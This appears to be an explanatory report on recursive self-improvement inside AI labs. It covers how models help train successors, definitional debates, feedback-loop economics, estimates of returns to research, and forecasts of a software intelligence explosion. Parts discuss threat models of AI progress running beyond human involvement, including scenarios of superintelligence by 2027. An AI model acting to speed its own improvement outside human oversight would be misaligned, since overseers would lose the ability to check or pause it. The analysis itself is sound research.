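# Recursive self-improvement inside AI labs and what limits its speed

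## How a lab's own models feed into the next ones

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. For decades, people only speculated about a machine that could redesign itself, but recursive self-improvement is now part of everyday work at the companies that train the most capable models. Staff at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their newest model to write code, run experiments and prepare to train the next one.

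People disagree about how fast this cycle can run and how much each round adds. If better models shorten the work of making still better ones, AI progress could speed up with no extra staff or chips. But if models can't help with the slow part of the work, a lab's engineers may become several times more productive while its overall progress changes little.

### Once round the loop

The internal loop from a lab's newest model (model N) to its successor (model N+1) starts when the lab's own staff begin using model N, often before any public release. This is usually called internal deployment. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, charts internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its launch. Staff use the model partly through conversation and increasingly through agents, programs in which the model runs commands, reads the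 results and continues for hours with little supervision.

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run and how to interpret the results). *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes research as a grind for small gains far more often than a search for new paradigms: a tweak to the model's architecture, a cleaner dataset, a better training tool.

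In a hypothetical example of such a gain, a researcher suspects that the lab's filter for training text discards useful material. She describes the hunch to model N, which suggests several other filters. Agents write the code for each one and start a set of small training runs, because a full-sized run is far too expensive for testing a guess. They report which filter did best, and the researcher decides whether to believe the result. Anthropic tests every model it releases on a small version of this cycle. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

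A model can also produce some of the training material for its successor, such as worked examples or automatically marked practice tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists training on self-generated data among the ways AI systems now help improve themselves.

The next stage is the large training run, where things break. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days.

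Once model N+1 is good enough, the lab tests it on benchmarks and on its own staff's work, fixes what it can, and hands it to the people who had been using model N, which completes the loop. The time one loop takes is the generation time, a term that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Some loops don't need a new model. An AI system can rewrite its own harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. It can also help design better chips, but the benefit arrives only after a factory has made them.

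People still make several of the decisions in the loop. They choose which problems to work on, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude remains well behind its staff at this. They also divide the lab's computing power between rival projects. Hyperdimensional expects that to remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which looks much harder to automate than coding.

### The case of GPT-5.3-Codex

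On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The claim is more useful than most of its kind because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists the jobs the model did.

OpenAI's research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, find bugs in how the software presented context, and trace the cause of a low cache hit rate (a sign that the system was recomputing results it could have stored). During alpha testing, one researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to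 count clarifying questions, positive and negative user reactions and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report. At launch, it adjusted the number of chips in service as traffic rose and fell.

Nearly all of this is help with training, testing and serving a model. OpenAI mentions no new architecture or learning method from the model and gives no figure for the time saved. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped with later versions of the same model, rather than a finished model building a separate successor, though some of the work that OpenAI credits to "Codex" may have run on the previous release.

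When OpenAI's coding agent fixes a bug in the training of a coding agent, the result can be a better agent, which then works on the next bug. Even routine work is part of the self-improvement loop if its results feed back in this way. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) dismissed the headline "Codex built itself" as an overstatement, since other software firms were using AI for much the same chores. The chores are similar, but when a bank's agent fixes a bug, it improves the bank's software rather than the agent.

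### One phrase, several meanings

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would also be better than people at designing its successors. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would soon outclass human beings. Good did not mean this as a warning, since his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

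The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, with popularising it and plausibly coining it, and cites his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. According to a reader's summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that can make significant progress in developing other processes should either flatline or go "FOOM" once it is turned on itself, and progress on anything like a human scale is very unlikely. So far, the loop inside today's labs has looked rather like that human-scale progress. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself, since people still do a good part of the work.

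People have since used "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply it whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Forethought also uses the phrase this broadly, including for cases in which humans still do almost everything. METR lists Lambert among those who require feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Anthropic requires a system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

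Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, it has been under way for years, but by Anthropic's definition it has not happened yet. Even one person may need more than one definition. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates a "maximalist" version (a system that designs its successor on its own) from a "prosaic" one (a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity). Chen and colleagues similarly complain that terms in the research literature such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" blur very different ambitions.

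Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists writing in September 2026, use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their title but avoid it as a technical term, with good reason. Almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement at some point, so the loosest definition excludes almost nothing. A definition that requires full autonomy is stricter, but it doesn't determine how fast progress is. A lab could automate all of its research and still slow down because good ideas had become scarce or its agents had to wait for computing power. Good did not account for this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A lab could also speed up while people still did part of the research.

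The economists ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They distinguish this from an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration could be brief or modest and still matter a great deal.

### What sets the speed

The pace of the internal loop depends on the gain per cycle and the length of each cycle. Suppose each new model is 30 per cent better than the last and a cycle takes three months. Over a year, four cycles would multiply capability by about 2.9 (1.3⁴). If the lab cut the cycle to one month and kept the same gain, twelve cycles would multiply capability by about 23. To match that in four cycles, each new model would have to be about 120 per cent better than the last.

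A shorter cycle is worth this much only if each model still improves by as much, and a month leaves less time for experiments than a quarter does. If the monthly models each improved by a little over 9 per cent, the year would end at 2.9 again, and the lab would have released more models without making faster progress.

Calling something "30 per cent better" also requires a scale, and the choice of scale is partly a convention. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings (the usual measure of playing strength) but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

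The arithmetic also assumes that each gain helps produce the next, which using AI in a lab does not guarantee. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky describes a friend who buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and plans to spend the $500 it pays each year. The payments make him better off, but they don't compound because he doesn't reinvest them. A lab would be in the same position if its first good coding agent gave it a lasting speed-up and later agents added no further speed-up.

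Economists measure how strongly gains feed back with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to a chain of causes inside a lab:

- Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose by a factor of 700.
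- Capability, *C*, rises with *A*, because the same chips now train a better model.
- The rate of improvement, *Ȧ* (the amount by which *A* grows in a given time), rises with *C*, because a better model helps the lab to find further improvements.

Loop strength is the product of the elasticities around the loop:

loop strength = (elasticity of *C* to *A*) × (elasticity of *Ȧ* to *C*)

As a hypothetical example, if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent, the loop strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the two elasticities are multiplied, a low value for either one is enough to make the loop weak. If agents produced ideas faster than the lab could test them, the second elasticity would fall towards zero, and so would the loop strength, however much efficiency gains raised capability.

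Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, without passing through AI capability. Past discoveries can make new ones easier by supplying tools and understanding, or harder by using up the easy ideas. Total feedback is this direct effect plus the loop strength. If the direct effect in the example were 0.3, total feedback would be 0.7.

The critical value is one. When efficiency rises by one per cent, the rate of improvement has to rise by one per cent as well just to keep the same percentage growth. A larger jump makes the three cases easier to see. Suppose efficiency quadruples while staff and chips stay fixed:

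| Total feedback | Rate of improvement | Percentage growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | halves | progress fades |
| 1 | quadruples | stays the same | progress stays exponential |
| 1.5 | rises eightfold | doubles | progress accelerates |

"Fades" means that progress slows in percentage terms. With total feedback at 0.5, the lab finds more improvements each year, but each year's improvements are a smaller percentage of what it already has. The model that gets 30 per cent better every three months belongs in the middle row if staff and chips stay fixed.

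Labs kept adding staff and chips during the steady exponential progress of recent years. Growth in those inputs can keep progress exponential even when total feedback is well below one, so the steady pace doesn't imply that total feedback is about one. Economists explain steady growth in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, in the same way.

The elasticities can also change as the work proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. If kernels already run at half their maximum efficiency, AI can double it once, and then no further gains are possible there. A lab might therefore see a real acceleration that lasts only until the easily improved parts of the system approach their limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model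 training than others.

### The outside loop and the three views

All of this assumes the lab's chips and staff stay constant, but in practice they grow. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips, power and data used to build even better ones. This outside loop can relieve shortages that better software cannot, but its speed depends on how long sales, financing and construction take.

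There are three views on how much future progress will depend on the internal loop and how much on the outside economy. The first is that the internal loop can accelerate by itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips, because better software makes better AI researchers, who then find better software. The second is that experiments and unautomated work slow the loop, because agents that write code in minutes still wait days for a training run to finish or for a person to approve the result. The third is that the outside economy sets the pace, because the largest gains need more chips and more contact with customers than any lab can supply from within.

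The first view holds only if cycles can keep getting shorter, or if each better model adds enough to the lab's output to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The second view is much weaker if labs learn to draw the same lessons from fewer or smaller experiments. The third depends heavily on whether a lab's own staff and agents can find a model's faults as well as millions of users can, and on how quickly spending produces working data centres. A lab or a government can also deliberately slow a loop that would otherwise have accelerated, which complicates all three views.

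## The view that the internal loop can accelerate by itself

The argument that the loop can accelerate by itself starts with software, which a lab can improve faster than it can add computing power. New chips and data centres take years to build, but a lab that finds a better training method can soon use the improved model to look for the next one. This is one reason why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses mostly on software. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

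A software intelligence explosion is a drastic acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone. Software here means everything except the chips, namely training algorithms, data, code and the harness around a model. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress would speed up, hold steady or fade if a lab got no more chips once its AI systems could do every task in AI research. A real lab would probably keep buying chips, so they consider an intelligence explosion even more likely than their fixed-chip analysis suggests.

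Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without causing runaway acceleration. Chan and colleagues argue that this is because people still did most of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

### How many AI researchers a lab could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a lab's chips can generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers. With a roughly tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million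 to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that today's frontier labs employ.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers. The cost assumption could be badly wrong at first. Eth and Davidson consider an early system that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this stage to be short because software improvements would keep reducing the cost.

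Chan and colleagues argue that 20 million extra researchers could matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if labs had only a tenth of their present researchers. The slowdown is plausible, but losing researchers and gaining them may not have equal and opposite effects. After a cut, each remaining researcher would have more chips to use, whereas the 20 million new ones would have to share the existing stock.

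Even so large a workforce might bring only a single jump in speed, unless each software improvement also made the next one arrive sooner.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with a toy model. A lab has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the ideas in every two papers double the software's efficiency at first. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling will need more papers because the easy ideas have been used, but twice as many researchers will be writing them.

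| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | progress stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Progress still accelerates in the last one because the number of papers needed rises by only half while the number of researchers doubles. If that continued forever, software would become infinitely good after eight months, so the toy model has to break down somewhere.

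Chan and colleagues use a more general version, which economists developed to study innovation. Here *A* stands for software quality, *E* is the amount of research labour, and *Ȧ* is again the rate of improvement:

*Ȧ* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

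*Ȧ*/*A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Better software therefore slows percentage growth unless research labour increases. While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software supplies the labour. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

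*Ȧ*/*A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *c* is another constant (*k*^λ). Growth gets faster as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above one. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, total feedback in this model is 1 + λ − β, which is above one in the same cases.

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates research. If research labour grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows at *r* times that rate. In a field where software quality doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, *r* is about 1.4.

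Progress would still be fast at first with an *r* below one. Suppose software quality is doubling in a month when full automation begins. With an *r* of 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to today's rate of AI progress from software and chips together. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

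### What the history of AI research suggests

Eth and Davidson relied on early estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In computer vision, the median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas of software, central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced new estimates of λ and β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and software quality by using existing estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had become more efficient. They then found the values of λ and β that best fitted the two.

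The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models, the most relevant field, runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above one. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below one. The estimates favour acceleration but don't rule out a loop that fades.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.

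- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
- The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software now takes to double the efficiency of training.
- Nine doublings, a little more than necessary, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

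After those 17 months, the lab would make as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace. The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from suddenly having millions of AI researchers. But it assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, slows progress.

The result depends heavily on λ and β separately, as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would improve software about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above one unrealistic. They say the available data can't determine either exponent well and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If λ is 0.3 and *r* stays the same, the growth rate takes about six years to rise tenfold instead of 17 months. A research team can therefore be right that *r* is above one but badly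 wrong about how soon the acceleration would be noticeable.

### How fast and how far

The figure of 0.3 is the median in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden turn the argument into a forecast. They give about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Both forecasts assume that AI has already automated AI research, that the lab's stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check it.

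Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, each time drawing values for the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume this initially speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The gain is much smaller than 900 because the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow to match and researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The evidence for the range includes a survey of just five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ran from 2 to 20 times.

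They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To reach that median, they start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it in five steps:

| Step | Reason | *r* after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it | more efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raise it by 45 per cent | fine-tuning, prompting and better harnesses bring further gains | 4 |
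| Cut it by a quarter | computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply it by 9/16 | researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger computers | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments matter most because, without them, the two cuts for fixed hardware would lower *r* from 1.4 to about 0.6. The evidence for doubling *r* is thin. Davidson and Houlden settle on a factor of 2, while small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The doubling makes a fair case for acceleration possible, but it is hard to get *r* above one from the same data without it.

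Davidson and Houlden expect even a successful explosion to end eventually, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware. They estimate how much room for improvement remains by comparing AI training with human learning. Training the first fully automated researchers might take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning could be improved on too, since people have short lives and spend most of their time on things other than study. Davidson and Houlden conclude that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient (10⁶ to 10¹⁶), and acknowledge that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

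In their simulations, *r* falls by the same amount each time software quality doubles and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below one after about a sixth of the doublings needed to get there. From then on progress slows, though it may remain much faster than today's for a long time. Nobody knows whether *r* would decline this steadily. It could fall much sooner if the later improvements need huge experiments, or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

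The 60 per cent figure is the chance that software alone fits three years of overall AI progress into one, not the chance that the loop accelerates. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software, so software would have to improve six times as fast as before. Their range for the initial jump already gives a 60 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least that size. Fitting ten years into one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the same range gives that a 17 per cent chance. The feedback loop raises the pace in some simulation runs and lowers it in others, but the full simulations give 57 and 18 per cent, close to the results from the initial jump alone. By coincidence, Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that *r* starts above one at about 60 per cent.

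A large jump in the pace of research would matter even if progress then stopped accelerating, but a one-time jump and continued acceleration require different evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the difference precisely with a separate model, which divides how strongly gains feed back into research by how quickly further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above one, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. In the basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so a steep rise in a benchmark score doesn't show that the loop is amplifying itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary at first, and the length of the development cycle limits how fast it can amplify gains. Burtsev also shows that labs that learn from each other can cross the threshold together when none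 would alone. Estimates of *r* for a single lab might therefore miss part of the loop.

### How far to trust *r*

Eth, Davidson and Chan's group reach broadly similar conclusions, but their papers aren't independent. Davidson worked on all three and Eth on two. All three also rely on estimates of *r* that use the same basic method, so their agreement wouldn't make up for a flaw in that method.

One serious problem is that *r* is estimated from years in which computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates too high. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

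Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on computing power rather than people. On a standard economic assumption, labour contributes about a third of the research input, and if the chips stay fixed, only that third can grow. That cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. When they replaced the count of papers with the growth of OpenAI's own staff and computing budget, *r* was about 0.96 even before the cut for fixed chips.

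The usual replies to the argument that computing power limits research are that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs and that labs can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The strength of these replies depends on how far labour can replace computing power in research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four labs. Even if labour largely can't replace computing power, progress may still speed up a lot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times as fast.

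The count of papers is a poor measure of research labour for other reasons too. (Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of authors, which has much the same weaknesses.) Many people who train models at labs publish little. A count of language-model papers also leaves out relevant work from other fields, such as the computer-vision research that largely gave rise to the residual connections used in language models. A broader count would include that research, but also a great deal of work that has nothing to do with language models.

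This does not necessarily make *r* too high. Leaving out a field biases the estimate only if that field grew at a different rate from those counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs. If so, adding it to the lab-based measure would lower the measured growth of research effort, and the same software progress would imply a higher *r*. Their measure of progress is also rough, because they had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume steady progress.

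The step from better software to more researchers is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates of *r* use the efficiency of training. More efficient training mostly gives a lab a more capable model, while software that is twice as efficient to run lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

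With their values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency is worth at least 0.72 per cent more researchers (1.01/1.40). Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run. At the low end, each 1 per cent gain in training efficiency is worth only about 0.5 per cent more researchers, so higher capability would have to make up the difference.

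The internal loop might easily accelerate by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may never match one genius, so a more capable model could be worth far more than extra copies of the old one. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than the measures of efficiency, which would lower *r*. There is little data on how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth, for people or for AI.

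A final problem is that economists devised the underlying formula for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times in a year or two. The formula sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress at once. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Chan and colleagues concede all this. It is a strong reason to ignore the most extreme curves, but a much weaker reason to doubt that progress could become three or five times as fast.

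Davidson and Houlden tested two other weaknesses. When they made training runs compete with other improvements for the available time, their forecasts barely changed. They also simulated a gradual approach to full automation, in which weaker AI systems make the easy discoveries first. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59 per cent, almost the same as before, and the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32 per cent. But for this version they also assumed a higher starting *r* and more room for improvement, because the simulation begins with less advanced software. They say they don't have much faith in the specific numbers.

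Ho and Whitfill argue that further modelling of the same data won't settle the question, and they propose experiments instead. For example, a lab could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group improves its software. That would directly test whether researchers or chips drive progress. But some findings may hold only at the largest scale, where few organisations can afford to run experiments.

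### When research might become fully automated

All these calculations start from the point at which AI can do all of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in his May essay *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gives about 30 per cent for 2027 and bases his case mainly on benchmark trends. Clark calls his view reluctant, but he works for a company that hopes to profit from such systems, and he also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

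Clark's forecast is about automation, and the loop could still fade afterwards. Multiplying his 60 per cent by Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year would give a 36 per cent chance of both. This is only a rough guide, because Davidson and Houlden assume a workforce 900 times as productive as today's, which Clark's definition doesn't require.

Opinion was divided in 2025, when AI systems did much less of this work. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results in tests of research ability. With 18 participants, the survey was better suited to finding out where people disagreed than to measuring expert opinion. *When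 AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts also disagreed about the chances of a major surprise from automated research. Some observers at the time saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Chan and colleagues reported that by September 2026, AI wrote most of the code at some labs. They judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

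## The view that experiments and unautomated work hold the loop back

When AI writes a lab's code, the lab usually still has to train a model to find out whether the code produces a better one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent several weeks trying to improve a model's architecture. The agent spent about 90 per cent of that time waiting for chips or for training to finish. Even if it had done all its thinking instantly, the project would have been only about a tenth shorter.

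The agent ran one job at a time, so more chips would have let it test several ideas at once. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If a lab already has more good ideas than it can test, a million AI researchers would add ideas but no capacity for training runs. Smarter researchers would choose better among the ideas, but two may look equally good until someone tries them. If the tests also have to grow with the models, the lab will be able to run fewer of them each year on the same chips.

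### Where the computing power goes

Labs already use far more computing power to find out what works than to train the models they release. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing power for research and development in 2024, Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million, or 10 per cent, to final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, so experiments took at most 90 per cent. Epoch AI based this breakdown on reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of what each new model's final training run cost.

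OpenAI does not seem to be unusual. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI, in a March 2026 update, estimated similar ratios for Chinese developers, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) did the same for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Research spending can grow while final runs shrink. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, the year of GPT-5, whose final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's.

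Even forecasters who expect rapid self-improvement think that experiments will need more computing power than the AI systems that do the research. *Compute Forecast* is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence by about 2027. It projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run its AI researchers.

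A lab may spend heavily on experiments because they are good value, and it might manage with fewer if it had better researchers. Its spending therefore doesn't prove that it needs them all. Whether the loop stalls depends on how far research labour can replace experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. On a farm, tractors are substitutes for many labourers, but a tractor and its driver are complements, because a second driver is little use without a second tractor. In AI research, labour substitutes for computing power when a careful researcher answers with one experiment a question that would take a careless one three. The two are complements if every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, no matter who thought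 of it.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that covers both cases, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

*F* = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is one, the formula reduces to *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

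The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when the lab adds labour, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and the lab's computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below one, adding labour without adding compute can raise research effort only up to a limit. If labour and compute have equal weights, a σ of 0.83 gives the 30-fold limit in Forethought's discussion of compute bottlenecks.

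Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would become explosive on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, the shortage of computing power doesn't matter in the long run, and progress explodes if the returns to research, *r*, exceed one. If σ equals one, only labour's share of *r* counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third. If σ is below one, progress explodes only if each advance makes further proportional advances easier to find. In that case, a human staff of constant size would have been enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

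### Four labs and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data cover DeepMind for the whole period and DeepSeek for only the last two years. Each of the 27 observations records one lab's headcount, average wage, chip rental price and the computing power it used for training in one year.

Their method assumes that each lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing power that will do its research. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, the lab should shift towards computing power, and the size of the shift gives σ. If relative wages double, σ is zero when computing power per employee stays the same and one when it also doubles.

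In the simpler version of the model, the estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Each doubling of relative wages went with about six times as much computing power per employee (2^2.58), so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes.

The alternative version counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run:

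number of near-frontier experiments = *x* × (research compute / training compute)

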